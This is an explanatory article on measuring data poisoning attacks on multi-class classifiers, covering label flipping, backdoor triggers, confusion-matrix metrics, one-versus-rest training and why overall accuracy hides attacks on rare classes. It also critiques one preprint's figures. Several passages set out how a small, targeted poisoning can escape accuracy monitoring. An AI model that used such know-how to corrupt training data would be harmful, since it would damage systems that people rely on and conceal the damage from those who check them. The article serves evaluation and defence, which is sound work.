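# Measuring Poisoning Attacks on Multi-Class Classifiers: Attack Success Rate, Macro-F1 and the Limits of Accuracy

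## Data poisoning, multi-class classifiers and the confusion matrix

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from. The target is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as spam or legitimate mail for an email, or dog, cat or parrot for a photograph. A classifier with more than two classes is a multi-class classifier. Developers collect a training set of examples with their correct labels, and a learning procedure adjusts the model until it reproduces those labels as well as it can. Some procedures handle all the classes at once, while others assemble the classifier from several two-class ones (one-versus-rest training). The developers then check the model on a test set of examples that were not used in training.

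All of this assumes that the training examples are representative of the data the classifier will later process, and an attacker with access to the training set can make that assumption false. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers, defines poisoning as manipulating training data to compromise a model's performance at test time. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) dates the first known case to 2006, when the target was a system that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. An attack on spam filters followed in 2008.

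The simplest way to poison a training set is label flipping, in which the attacker changes some labels and leaves the rest of the data alone. *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022) gives an example in which the attacker relabels some training pictures of dogs as parrots and some pictures of parrots as dogs. Training fits the false labels along with the true ones, which shifts the boundary between the two classes, and the model then misclassifies some ordinary dogs. Flipping can also go in only one direction. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) examines a version in which the attacker picks a source class and a target class, then gives the target label to every source-class example they control.

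Besides attacks that change labels, *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that alter the inputs but keep the labels correct, alter both, or add fabricated examples. In every case, the poisoning rate is the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added. The clean model is trained on the untampered training set, and the poisoned model is trained by the same procedure on the tampered one.

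Poisoning differs from evasion, in which the attacker tampers with inputs at test time. Cinà's doctoral thesis, *Vulnerability of Machine Learning*, gives the example of a spammer who rewrites a message until it gets past the filter. Evasion leaves the filter unchanged, whereas poisoning corrupts it so that it makes mistakes on messages nobody has altered. The two attacks therefore call for different comparisons. An evaluator measures evasion by running one model on original and altered inputs, and measures poisoning by running a clean model and a poisoned model on the same test set.

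### What the attacker wants

In an indiscriminate or availability attack, the attacker wants more errors of any kind, on any input, so that the classifier becomes useless. NIST notes that such attacks usually show up in the standard performance measures because the damage is large and widespread. It also notes that label flipping may need a large percentage of poisoned examples to do this kind of damage. A careful developer might notice that many wrong labels.

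Other attackers care only about causing errors on one class. *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020) treats this as a separate goal and criticizes earlier work for mostly lowering overall accuracy while ignoring the error of each class. Attackers can also target a group that doesn't correspond to a class. *Understanding Variation in Subpopulation Susceptibility to Poisoning Attacks* (2023) considers attackers who want a higher error rate, or a particular output, on a defined subset of the data. *Fragile Giants* (2024) adds the condition that predictions outside the subset should not change.

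An attacker may also target a single input, such as a file he plans to submit next month. He then has good reason to keep the model accurate on everything else, since a general decline could prompt an investigation. Misclassifying the chosen input lowers accuracy on a 10,000-point test set by 0.01 percentage points if the test set includes that input, which it usually will not.

In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a trigger, such as a small patch in the corner of an image, to some training examples and gives those examples a label of his choice. The model learns to connect the trigger with that label. It behaves more or less normally on ordinary inputs but produces the attacker's label on inputs that carry the trigger. The attacker must therefore poison the training set and later add the trigger to any input he wants the model to misclassify.

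Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, put a backdoor and random label flipping side by side. One of their datasets was MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, from which they took 8,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Logistic regression, a simple linear model, reached 90.05% accuracy on clean data. After they had replaced 20% of the training labels with random wrong ones, it reached 83.00%. For the backdoor they stamped a white square of three by three pixels on training images and labelled those images 0. At the same poisoning rate accuracy was 89.80%, a quarter of a point below the clean model, yet the model assigned 98.84% of the test images with the square to class 0. (None of those test images showed a 0.)

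The study is small, with a single random seed and classes of about equal size, and one of its results complicates the contrast between label flipping and backdoors. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, lost only 0.75 points of accuracy when the researchers flipped 20% of the labels. So indiscriminate flipping does not always lower accuracy noticeably, and the effect depends on the learning procedure. The backdoor result has a firmer basis, because an ordinary test set contains no triggers and no metric calculated from it can measure how the model responds to one. Khan and Abusaqer had to stamp the square on test images and run the model again to find out.

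### Any error, or a particular error

With more than two classes, an attacker's goal can also include which wrong label a point receives. Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues (2017) brought this into the study of poisoning in *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*. By their account, all earlier work had poisoned two-class learners. Existing descriptions of an attacker's goal covered the kind of harm (evading detection, disrupting normal service or leaking private information) and how selectively the attack targeted its victims. They added a third characteristic, error specificity. An error-generic attack succeeds when a point receives any wrong label, while an error-specific attack succeeds only when the point receives the wrong label the attacker chose.

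With two classes, error-generic and error-specific attacks have the same goal, because each point has only one wrong label. If a spam filter errs on a spam message, for example, it must have labelled the message legitimate. Let *y* be the true label of a point, *t* the wrong label that the attacker wants, and *p* the model's prediction. An error-generic attack succeeds when *p* ≠ *y*, and an error-specific attack succeeds when *p* = *t*. With *K* classes, *p* = *t* always implies *p* ≠ *y*, but the other *K* − 2 wrong labels satisfy only *p* ≠ *y*. There are no such labels with two classes, and eight with the ten digits.

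An attacker facing a two-class classifier can choose which points to have misclassified, but not which wrong label they receive, because each point has only one. A spammer, for example, wants spam to be labelled legitimate and gains nothing when the filter blocks somebody's legitimate mail.

Muñoz-González and colleagues distinguish the generic and specific cases by what the attacker tries to optimise. In the generic case, the attacker tries to maximise the poisoned model's loss, a numerical penalty for wrong or unconfident predictions, on a set of held-out points with their true labels. In the specific case, the attacker replaces the labels of the same points with the desired ones and tries to minimise the loss on this relabelled set. The attacker can keep the true labels for any points whose classification should be left undisturbed.

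They tried both attacks on MNIST, against multi-class logistic regression trained on 1,000 images, and averaged the results over ten random splits of the data. In the generic attack, they added up to 60 poisoned images, fewer than 6% of the training set. The error rate almost doubled, and it rose by similar amounts across the digits, although some, such as 5, were easier to poison than others. In the specific attack, they tried to get 8s classified as 3s and added up to 40 poisoned images, fewer than 4%. The error rate on 8s rose from roughly 20% to roughly 50%. Errors on 3s increased slightly as a side effect, and the other digits were not much affected.

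An error rate for the digit 8 does not show whether the misclassified 8s became 3s or were scattered over the other nine digits. Muñoz-González and colleagues therefore tabulated true digits against predicted digits for the clean model and the poisoned one, and subtracted the first table from the second. The increase was concentrated in a single cell, 8s classified as 3s. For the specific attack, they also plotted the test error measured against the attacker's labels, so a falling curve meant the attack was succeeding, unlike with an ordinary error rate.

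The experiments cover one simple model and one dataset. When the attack was tried on a small neural network, with three digits and under 1% of points poisoned, the error rate hardly changed. But the distinction does not depend on how well the attack works, and it soon became standard. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a review of ten years of research on attacks against machine learning, uses the same two categories.

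The word "targeted" still has no settled meaning. Muñoz-González and colleagues reserve it for attacks on a specific set of points, and they warn that other researchers had used it for attacks that seek a specific wrong label. NIST uses it in both senses, for the choice of label in evasion and for the choice of points in poisoning. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* applies it to flips from one whole class to another. *Securing AI Systems* (2025) counts backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, while Cinà separates the two, arguing that a targeted attack concerns a few chosen samples and a backdoor concerns every sample with the trigger. To interpret a success rate for a "targeted" attack, a reader therefore needs to know which points the researchers counted and which wrong labels they accepted as a success.

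### The confusion matrix

The table that Muñoz-González and colleagues subtracted is a confusion matrix. It has one row for each true class and one column for each predicted class, and each cell holds the number of test points with that combination. Correct predictions lie on the diagonal from top left to bottom right, and every other cell counts one particular kind of mistake. (Some authors put the true classes in the columns, so it is worth checking before reading off any numbers.)

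Write *n*(*i*, *j*) for the number of test points of class *i* that the model assigns to class *j*. Four measures follow from these counts:

- **Accuracy** is the sum of the diagonal cells divided by the number of test points. It is the share of all predictions that are correct.
- **Recall** of class *i* is *n*(*i*, *i*) divided by the total of row *i*. It is the share of that class's test points that the model labels correctly.
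- **Precision** of class *j* is *n*(*j*, *j*) divided by the total of column *j*. It is the share of the points assigned to a class that really belong to it.
- **Pair confusion rate** from class *i* to class *j* is *n*(*i*, *j*) divided by the total of row *i*, where *i* and *j* are different classes. It is the share of one class's test points that the model assigns to one particular other class.

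Accuracy is a single number for the whole confusion matrix. Recall and precision each give one number per class, and the pair confusion rate gives one for every ordered pair of distinct classes, or 90 for ten digits. The rate from 8 to 3 need not be close to the rate from 3 to 8.

Recall and the pair confusion rates in a row are all fractions of the row total, and together they add up to 100%. Muñoz-González and colleagues found an error rate of about 20% for the digit 8 before the attack, which means that recall was about 80% and the nine pair confusion rates in that row added up to the other 20%. When recall falls, at least one of those rates has risen, but recall doesn't show which. For an error-specific attack, the pair confusion rate from the source class to the target class measures the error the attacker wants to cause.

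Precision is calculated down a column of the confusion matrix, so it depends on how the model classifies points from other classes. If a poisoned model starts labelling dogs as "parrot", the precision of "parrot" falls even if the model classifies actual parrots as well as before. Precision also depends on how many points of each class the test set contains, because a column combines counts from different rows. With twice as many dogs in the test set, twice as many would be misclassified as parrots. If the model never predicts a class, that class's column contains only zeros and its precision is undefined.

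*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* defines recall in the same way and counts, for each pair of classes, the points that the clean model already misassigns. Dividing that count by the row total gives the pair confusion rate, so that classes of different sizes can be compared. Both the count and the rate need a clean baseline, because a model may often confuse two similar classes without any attacker.

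### A running example

The numbers in this example are invented. A classifier sorts inputs into four classes, and its test set has 1,000 points: 500 of class A, 300 of class B, 120 of class C and 80 of class D. Classes C and D look alike, and even the clean model mixes them up fairly often. An attacker wants the classifier to label members of D as C, so D is the source class and C is the target class. Muñoz-González and colleagues call this kind of attack error-specific.

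Clean model:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| B | 12 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 90 | 30 | 120 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 24 | 56 | 80 |

Poisoned model:

| True class | Predicted A | Predicted B | Predicted C | Predicted D | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 490 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 500 |
| B | 12 | 288 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
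| C | 0 | 0 | 114 | 6 | 120 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 72 | 8 | 80 |

The row totals are the same in both tables because both models are evaluated on the same test set, with its true labels unchanged. The rows for A and B are identical, so the poisoning had no effect on those 800 points.

The diagonal of the first table adds up to 490 + 288 + 90 + 56 = 924, so the clean model's accuracy is 92.4%. The poisoned model's diagonal adds up to 490 + 288 + 114 + 8 = 900, so its accuracy is 90.0%. The attack lowers the recall of D from 70% (56 out of 80) to 10% (8 out of 80).

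In the same pair of tables, accuracy falls by 2.4 percentage points and the recall of class D falls by 60. A developer who looked only at accuracy might put the loss down to an unlucky training run. A user whose inputs belong to class D would find that the classifier, which used to be right seven times out of ten, is now right once in ten.

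## How one-versus-rest training makes every subproblem imbalanced

Some learning procedures can only separate two classes, so a developer who wants to use one on a problem with more classes has to split the problem up. Faouzi and Colliot (2023), in *Classic machine learning methods*, describe several ways to do this and call one-versus-rest, also known as one-versus-all, the most common and usually a good default. The developer turns a problem with *K* classes into *K* yes-or-no questions, such as "is this a D or something else?", and trains one binary classifier for each.

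### The procedure

The developer makes four copies of the training set, one for each class in the running example. The copies have the same inputs but different labels. In the first copy, members of A are labeled 1 (positive) and all other points are labeled 0 (negative). In the second, only members of B are positive, and so on. A training point with original label *y* is labeled 1 in copy *k* if *y* = *k* and 0 otherwise. Every point is therefore positive in one copy and negative in the other *K* − 1.

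The learning procedure then runs once on each copy and produces four binary classifiers. Each classifier calculates a score for a new input, which is higher the more the input resembles members of its class. The class with the highest score becomes the prediction, so the input gets a single label even if all four classifiers output "no" or two output "yes".

The main alternative is one-versus-one, which trains a classifier for every pair of classes and predicts the class with the most votes. It never merges classes, but it needs *K*(*K* − 1)/2 classifiers for *K* classes. With ten classes, that is 45 classifiers, compared with ten for one-versus-rest.

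### One positive to many negatives

With *K* equally large classes, each one-versus-rest subproblem has one positive for every *K* − 1 negatives. A classifier that labels every input negative has an accuracy of (*K* − 1)/*K*, which is 90% with ten classes and 99% with a hundred, even though it detects no members of its class.

Arafat, Tasmin and Poudel (2025) applied one-versus-rest logistic regression to a standard dataset of 178 wines from three Italian cultivars, with measurements of 13 chemical properties for each wine. Their training set had 47 positives and 95 negatives for Barolo, 57 and 85 for Grignolino, and 38 and 104 for Barbera. A classifier that labeled every wine "not Barbera" would be right for 73% of the training set.

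Unequal class sizes make some subproblems more imbalanced and others less so. In the running example, class A makes up half of the points, so A-versus-rest is balanced, while D-versus-rest has 8 positives for every 92 negatives. With three or more classes, at most one can reach half of the data, so all the other subproblems have more negatives than positives.

### Averaging the binary accuracies

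Averaging the accuracies of the *K* binary classifiers can understate how often the multi-class model is wrong. Suppose the evaluator counts the winning class as a "yes" and every other class as a "no". When the model assigns a point of class *i* to class *j*, the classifier for *i* produces a false negative and the classifier for *j* produces a false positive. The other *K* − 2 classifiers correctly answer "no", so each misclassified point produces exactly two wrong answers out of *K*.

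Let *e* be the error rate of the multi-class classifier, which is 1 minus its accuracy. Then:

average binary accuracy = 1 − 2*e*/*K*

With two classes, average binary accuracy is the same as ordinary accuracy. As the number of classes grows, the same error rate lowers the average by less. A ten-class model that misclassifies every test point still has an average binary accuracy of 80%, and a hundred-class model that does the same has 98%.

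In the running example the error rate rises from 7.6% to 10.0%, and the average goes only from 96.2% to 95.0%. These are the figures for the separate subproblems:

| Subproblem | Positives in test set | Always "no" | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A versus rest | 500 | 50.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| B versus rest | 300 | 70.0% | 97.8% | 97.8% |
| C versus rest | 120 | 88.0% | 94.6% | 92.2% |
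| D versus rest | 80 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 92.2% |
| Average | | 75.0% | 96.2% | 95.0% |

The poisoned model recognizes only 8 of the 80 members of D, yet its accuracy on D-versus-rest is 92.2%, 0.2 points better than always answering "no". Its accuracy on C-versus-rest is also 92.2%, although the attack made the model reject most members of D and accept too many points as C. Binary accuracy adds false negatives and false positives together, so it can't distinguish these two effects.

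The wine study seems to use an average of this kind. Arafat and colleagues report an average test accuracy of 98.15% for their better implementation. With 142 of the 178 wines in the training set, 36 remain for testing. No number of correct wines out of 36 gives 98.15%, but 106 correct answers to 108 yes-or-no questions, three for each wine, would. If each classifier applied its own cut-off between "yes" and "no", the formula above would not hold exactly, because a wine could receive two yeses or none. The two wrong answers could then mean zero, one or two misclassified wines, so the multi-class accuracy could be anywhere from 94.4% to 100%. The difference hardly matters for wine, but anyone comparing a clean model with a poisoned one needs to know which accuracy the evaluator calculated.

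### The path of a changed label

Suppose an attacker changes the label of one training point from D to C. The point turns from a positive into a negative in the copy for D-versus-rest, and from a negative into a mislabeled positive in the copy for C-versus-rest. It remains a negative in the copies for A and B.

The copies for A and B are identical to the clean ones, so training produces the same classifiers for these classes, apart from any differences caused by randomness in the procedure or by tuning shared settings for all four classifiers at once. Predictions for members of A and B could still change, because the attack might raise the score for C on some member of A above the score for A. This doesn't happen in the running example.

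A small share of the whole dataset can be a large share of one subproblem's positives. The running example specifies only a test set, so suppose the training set has the same proportions and is ten times as large: 5,000 members of A, 3,000 of B, 1,200 of C and 800 of D. The attacker relabels 400 members of D as C. The poisoning rate is only 4%, but D-versus-rest has lost half its positives, and those points are now among its negatives. C-versus-rest now has 1,600 positives instead of 1,200, and a quarter of them really belong to D.

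An attacker who relabels a share *r* of the training set, all from a class that makes up a share *s*, removes *r*/*s* of that class's positives. With *K* classes of equal size, *s* is 1/*K* and the fraction removed is *r* × *K*. Relabelling 1% of the training set therefore removes 10% of one class's positives when there are ten classes, and all of them when there are a hundred.

Random flipping spreads the label changes over every class. When Khan and Abusaqer replaced 20% of their MNIST labels, each digit lost about a fifth of its correctly labelled examples. An attacker targeting one digit could remove a fifth of its examples by relabelling about 2% of the dataset. An overall poisoning rate is therefore hard to interpret without the share of the source class that the attacker changed.

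This arithmetic does not predict how many errors a classifier will make. A classifier may still perform well after losing half its positive examples if the class is easy to recognize, while losing a tenth can do serious harm if the class is hard. Errors also depend on the learning procedure, and one common choice has a particular weakness in one-versus-rest training.

### The weakness of the hinge loss

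A support vector machine (SVM) is a binary classifier trained to separate two classes with the widest possible margin. Training minimizes the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − *yf*), where *y* is the label (+1 or −1) and *f* is the score. The loss is zero when a point is on the correct side of the boundary and its score has an absolute value of at least 1.

Consider a group of similar inputs, of which a share *p* belongs to the positive class. For scores between −1 and 1, the average hinge loss on the group is

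*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)(1 + *f*) = 1 + (1 − 2*p*)*f*

This is a straight line in *f*, so its lowest value is at one of the ends. The best score is +1 if *p* is above one half and −1 if it is below. *Multicategory Support Vector Machines* (Lee, Lin and Wahba, 2004) builds on a proof that an SVM approaches these scores, given enough data and a flexible enough model. So an SVM in a one-versus-rest scheme estimates only whether its class is more likely than all the others together, not how likely it is.

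That is enough when one class has a probability above one half, because its score will be near +1 and all the others near −1. But if three classes have probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25% for some input, the first class is the best guess, yet all three scores will be close to −1, and small chance variations in training will decide which is highest.

Logistic regression does not have this problem. Its loss, log(1 + exp(−*yf*)), averaged over the same group, is lowest at *f* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which rises steadily with *p*. The three scores would be about −0.41, −0.62 and −1.10. All three are negative, which means "no", but they are in the right order.

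Lee and colleagues constructed a three-class example to show the weakness of one-versus-rest training. The middle class is the most likely one in part of the range, but its probability barely reaches one half. They drew 100 training sets of 200 points and compared one-versus-rest SVMs with their own SVM, which trains on all classes jointly. On one such dataset, the one-versus-rest classifier for the middle class scored almost −1 everywhere, which amounts to labelling every point "not the middle class". The average test error was 43.07% for one-versus-rest and 39.51% for the joint SVM, while the lowest possible error was 38.41%.

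They chose this example to make one-versus-rest fail, and their other results are more mixed. In a simulation where one class had a probability above one half over most of the range, the two methods had nearly equal error rates, 38.1% and 38.2%. In two simulations where no class exceeded one half over much of the range, one-versus-rest had error rates of 61.3% and 59.7%, compared with 55.0% and 55.2% for the joint SVM. On real data the differences were small. Both methods had an error rate of 1.69% on the wine data, the joint SVM was between one and two points better on two other datasets, and one-versus-rest was almost two points better on a dataset of glass samples.

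Rifkin and Klautau (2004), in *In Defense of One-Vs-All Classification*, argue from their own experiments and a critical review of earlier ones that one-versus-rest is as accurate as any other scheme, provided the binary classifiers are well tuned. According to lecture slides from MIT, the joint SVM can only give a different result for inputs whose most likely class has a probability below one half. A problem can include some inputs like this without being hard as a whole, so the condition does not support the slides' further argument that the lowest possible error rate must exceed 50% and that the developer should probably model such a hard problem differently. In the first example of Lee and colleagues, the lowest possible error was well under 50%, and one-versus-rest still lost several points. A more convincing point in the slides is that the trouble comes from the linearity of the hinge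 loss, and that a squared loss would remove it without changing the one-versus-rest scheme.

Joint training alone doesn't solve the problem either. *Weston-Watkins Hinge Loss and Ordered Partitions* (2020) reviews proofs that two well-known joint versions of the hinge loss can also fail to pick the most likely class, whereas the version by Lee and colleagues does not have this flaw. In an experiment in *A Hybrid Loss for Multiclass and Structured Prediction* (2014), one label had a probability of 46% and the others shared the remaining 54% equally. The error with a joint hinge loss grew with the number of classes, while the error with a joint logistic loss stayed at 54%, the lowest possible.

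That joint version is the usual way to train logistic regression on several classes without splitting the task into binary subproblems. The model calculates a score *f*ₖ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, exp(*f*ₖ) divided by the sum of exp(*f*ⱼ) over all classes. Training adjusts all the scores together to make the correct labels as probable as possible. A small class still contributes few examples. Changing a label from D to C mainly affects the scores for those two classes, but the scores for A and B can also shift because the probabilities must add up to 100%.

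For poisoning, the weakness of the hinge loss matters most when an attacker spreads labels over several classes. Suppose random flipping relabels 60% of the inputs that clearly belong to D, 20% each as A, B and C. D is still the most common label, and logistic regression would ideally still choose it, but no label has a majority, so the SVM scores would all approach −1. If the attacker moves labels only from D to C, as in the running example, one of the two labels has a majority except in an exact tie, so in the ideal case both losses lead to the same prediction.

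### Work on poisoning linear models with several classes

Much of the research on poisoning SVMs and logistic regression uses only two classes. Cinà, Biggio and colleagues (2021) ran most of their experiments in *The Hammer and the Nut* on pairs of classes, but they also ran a short test with three. They trained linear SVMs on 400 images from each of two random triplets of MNIST digits, {3, 7, 5} and {9, 4, 0}. Their attack lowered accuracy on both triplets, and it did more damage when they regularized the SVM less, which let it fit its training data more closely.

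They do not say how they combined the three classes, and accuracy was their only measure. Accuracy is enough to show that the attack works as an indiscriminate attack, which was the aim. But with three equally common digits, an accuracy of 67% could mean that the model misclassifies a third of the examples of each digit or every example of one digit.

*Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses one-versus-rest explicitly. Its defense, FLORAL, trains an SVM against a simulated attacker who flips some influential labels in every round, so that the final model depends less on any of them. The multi-class version has one SVM and one simulated attacker per class. Each attacker picks the points that matter most to its own SVM. FLORAL then pools these points, changes the labels of a random selection and trains all the SVMs on the same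 altered dataset. A changed label therefore affects both the subproblem that loses a positive and the one that gains a mislabeled one, as it would in a real attack.

Bal and colleagues describe this version but report experiments only on two-class problems, which they score mainly by accuracy on correctly labelled test data. On MNIST 1s and 7s with 25% of the training labels poisoned, FLORAL's final accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 74.1% for an ordinary SVM. The two digits are about equally common, so accuracy is a reasonable summary. With ten classes, an evaluator would also need the recall of each class to check whether the defense protects them all.

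## Why accuracy barely moves when a rare class is attacked

Accuracy is the average of the per-class recalls, weighted by each class's share of the test set. A rare class has a small weight, so accuracy changes little even if the model misclassifies every example of that class.

### Accuracy as a weighted average

Let *N* be the number of test points and *N*(*i*) the number that belong to class *i*. Accuracy is the sum of the diagonal cells *n*(*i*, *i*) divided by *N*. Multiplying and dividing each term by *N*(*i*) gives

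*n*(*i*, *i*)/*N* = [*N*(*i*)/*N*] × [*n*(*i*, *i*)/*N*(*i*)]

The first factor is the class's share of the test set, *w*(*i*), and the second is its recall, *r*(*i*). Adding up over all classes,

accuracy = Σ *w*(*i*) × *r*(*i*)

The clean and poisoned models share one test set, so only the recalls can change:

change in accuracy = Σ *w*(*i*) × change in *r*(*i*)

Suppose an attack reduces one class's recall to zero without changing the recall of the other classes. Accuracy then falls by *w* × *r*, where *w* is the class's share of the test set and *r* is its clean recall. Errors on this class cannot lower accuracy any further, because recall cannot go below zero.

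In the running example, the ceilings are:

| Class | Share of test set | Clean recall | Ceiling on accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 98% | 49.0 points |
| B | 30% | 96% | 28.8 points |
| C | 12% | 75% | 9.0 points |
| D | 8% | 70% | 5.6 points |

The four ceilings add up to 92.4 points, which is the clean model's accuracy. If an attacker reduced the recall of class D to zero, accuracy would fall by 5.6 points. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if the recall of A dropped from 98% to about 87%, although the model would still recognize most members of A.

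The attack in the example lowers the recall of class D by 60 points, which by itself would lower accuracy by 4.8 points. Measured accuracy falls by only 2.4 points because the recall of class C rises.

The ceiling depends on the class proportions in the test set. If the evaluator tested the same models on 250 examples from each class, D's weight would be 25% and its ceiling would be 17.5 percentage points. With *K* equally large classes, each class can account for at most 1/*K* of accuracy, which is one percentage point when there are a hundred classes.

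### Trucks that became cars

*Poisoned Acoustics* (Dahme, 2025) applies this reasoning to a classifier that recognizes vehicles by their sound. The data are about 9,600 single-vehicle clips from *MELAUDIS* (Parineh, 2024), a collection of traffic sounds from Melbourne. Cars make up 84.4% of the clips, trams 6.3%, trucks and buses 2.7% each, motorcycles 2.6% and bicycles 2.3%.

Dahme converted each clip into a spectrogram, an image of the sound's frequencies over time, and trained a small neural network on these images. The attack changed the labels of some truck clips in the training set to "car" without altering the audio. Dahme ran each poisoning rate with three random seeds and measured success as the pair confusion rate from truck to car, which is the share of truck clips in the test set that the poisoned model classified as cars.

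| Truck labels changed | Stated poisoning rate | Accuracy | Test trucks classified as cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 87.6% | about 0% |
| 48 | 0.5% | 87.6% | 95.7% |
| 96 | 1.0% | 87.4% | 94.9% |
| 192 | 2.0% | 86.4% | 95.7% |

With 48 changed labels, the model misclassified nearly every truck as a car, but accuracy stayed at 87.6%. Dahme concludes that monitoring accuracy cannot detect an attack on a rare class, and offers a proof that accuracy can fall by no more than the class's share of the data. The general point is right and follows from the identity above, but the experiment is harder to accept as reported.

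### Checking the arithmetic

A program that answered "car" for every clip would be right about 84% of the time, only three or four points less often than the clean model. The clean model's accuracy also doesn't show how well it recognizes the other vehicles. It could get the same score by recognizing every car but only about a fifth of the other vehicles, or by recognizing all the other vehicles but missing about 15% of the cars.

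Dahme also reports a success rate of 94.87%, which fits 37 out of 39 trucks. Those 39 would be 15% of the 260 trucks in the dataset. If the test set also contains 15% of each other class, it has about 1,440 clips. A clean model that recognized nearly all the trucks would have got about 37 more of them right than the poisoned model did. The attack should therefore have lowered accuracy by about 2.6 points, but Dahme reports no fall.

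Gains in other classes could offset the loss. A model that stops predicting "truck" also stops mistaking cars for trucks, and a rise of about three points in the recall of cars would cancel the loss. Random variation between training runs could also hide it. Dahme argues that a loss of this size would be smaller than that variation, but gives no figures for how much accuracy varied between seeds.

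It is also possible that the clean model already missed most of the trucks. It classified almost none of them as cars, but it may have classified many as buses or trams. In that case the attack mostly replaced one wrong answer with another, which doesn't change accuracy. The clean model's recall for trucks would show whether it did miss most of them, but Dahme doesn't report it.

Accuracy is 1.2 points lower with 192 changed labels than with 48, but the share of trucks classified as cars is the same. Truck recall can't be above 4.3% in either case, so trucks can account for at most about 0.1 points of the difference. The rest must come from other classes or from chance.

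The number of changed labels is also inconsistent. Dahme counts about 182 trucks in the training set, so the attack could not have relabelled 192 of them. Perhaps it relabelled all the trucks, in which case the model trained without any examples of the class. The stated poisoning rates also seem to be fractions of the whole dataset, including the test clips. If 70% of all clips are in the training set, as with the trucks, 48 labels are about 0.7% of that set.

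Those 48 labels are also about 26% of the truck labels in the training set. Dahme mentions this and lists the small number of trucks as a limitation. The other 134 trucks were labelled correctly and outnumbered the mislabelled ones almost three to one, so a near-total collapse is somewhat surprising. It would make more sense if the clean model could barely tell trucks from cars, but then it would probably classify at least some trucks as cars, and its reported rate of doing so is about zero.

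### Problems with the bound

Dahme writes the limit as ΔAcc ≤ β, where β is the class's share of the training set, and states that it holds for any architecture and any attack method. But the limit depends on the class's share of the test set. The two shares are probably close in this experiment, but trucks would make up 16.7% of a test set with equal numbers of all six vehicles. If the model went from classifying every truck correctly to classifying none correctly, accuracy would then fall by 16.7 points, about six times the limit given by Dahme's formula.

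The bound covers only the loss from the attacked class, so it also assumes that the other classes, taken together, don't lose accuracy. If the attack reduced the recall of cars by five points, that alone would lower accuracy by 4.2 points, more than the trucks' entire share.

In a second experiment, Dahme also stamped a white 12-by-12-pixel square on the spectrograms of the relabelled trucks as a backdoor trigger. The poisoned model classified 94.87% of the test trucks as cars whether or not they carried the square. Dahme infers that a backdoor in a rare class turns into ordinary label flipping. In this experiment, the changed labels alone caused almost complete failure, so the trigger could add little. Dahme lists the confusion matrix as a control that detects label flipping but misses backdoors. It would have exposed this backdoor, because the model also misclassified nearly all the trucks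 without a square.

*Poisoned Acoustics* is a preprint by a single author, Dahme, who works outside academia as chief technology officer and a partner at the venture capital firm Hack VC. Its reference list gives an author and title for the recordings that don't match the dataset's own record, a small mistake that suggests nobody checked the text closely. None of this affects the identity, which holds for any confusion matrix, but the 87.6% accuracy before and after the attack should not be the main evidence for it.

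### Evidence from peer-reviewed work

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems*, a peer-reviewed security conference paper, gives a clearer example with classes of equal size. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send only their updates to a central server. Tolpegin and colleagues simulated 50 participants, some of them malicious, using CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. The malicious participants relabelled all their dog photographs as cats.

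When 40% of the participants were malicious, recall for the dog class fell from about 69% to zero, while accuracy fell 3.9 points, from 78.3% to 74.4%. Dogs make up a tenth of the test set, so misclassifying all of them can lower accuracy by at most about 6.9 points. Accuracy fell by less than that, so improvements in the other nine classes must have offset about 3.0 points of the loss.

Tolpegin and colleagues also measured how such attacks affected classes that were neither source nor target, using three source-target pairs on CIFAR-10 and three on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures. In milder attacks that lowered the source class's recall by 2 to 10 points, the recall changes in the eight uninvolved classes added up to at most 0.34 points. On a balanced test set, that changes accuracy by at most 0.034 points, so the assumption that the attack leaves these classes untouched is nearly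 correct.

*Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* also plots accuracy against source-class recall, with the axes scaled 1:10 because there are ten classes. This ratio matches the identity with *w* = 1/10. Tolpegin and colleagues add that such attacks would be much harder to notice with a hundred or more classes.

An attack on a handwritten-digit classifier also raised the error the attacker wanted much more than the overall error. *Poisoning Attacks with Generative Adversarial Nets* (2019) trained a neural network to generate poisoned examples and used them against a classifier trained on 10,000 data points. With 4% poisoning, the share of 3s classified as 5s rose from 1.1% to 13.1%, while the overall error increased only slightly. If 3s are a tenth of the test set, those additional mistakes lower accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

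### Groups smaller than a class

The same identity holds for any division of the test set into groups that don't overlap. The groups need not be classes, as long as every test point belongs to exactly one of them. Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, also peer-reviewed, use two groups: the subpopulation under attack and everything else. They call the rise in the error rate of the first group target damage and the rise in the error rate of the second collateral damage. If the subpopulation makes up a share *w* of the test set,

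fall in accuracy = *w* × target damage + (1 − *w*) × collateral damage

In an experiment on CIFAR-10, attackers sorted the images into 100 clusters of similar pictures and added mislabelled images that resembled the members of one cluster. Against a large pre-trained network, 126 poisoned images raised the error rate on one cluster by 74 percentage points. When the attackers added one poisoned image per cluster member, accuracy on the five worst-hit clusters fell by an average of 61.6 points, while accuracy on images outside the targeted cluster fell by an average of 1.3 points.

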